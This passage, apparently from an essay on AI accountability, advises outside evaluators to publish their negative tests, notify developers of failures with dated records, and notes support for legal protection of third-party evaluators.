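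Researchers should also publish the tests in which they found no failure. A developer may want to rely on them, and a claimant's expert will need to know how many tests the researchers ran before they found a failure.

The most valuable step may be to send the result to the developer and keep a dated copy of the message. The developer could then still argue that the finding was wrong or the remedy too expensive, but not that it was unaware of the danger. Security researchers already warn companies privately before publishing a flaw, to give them time to repair it. Some outside evaluators may hesitate because a company could accuse them of breaking its terms of use. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports broad support among workshop speakers for legal protection against such accusations.
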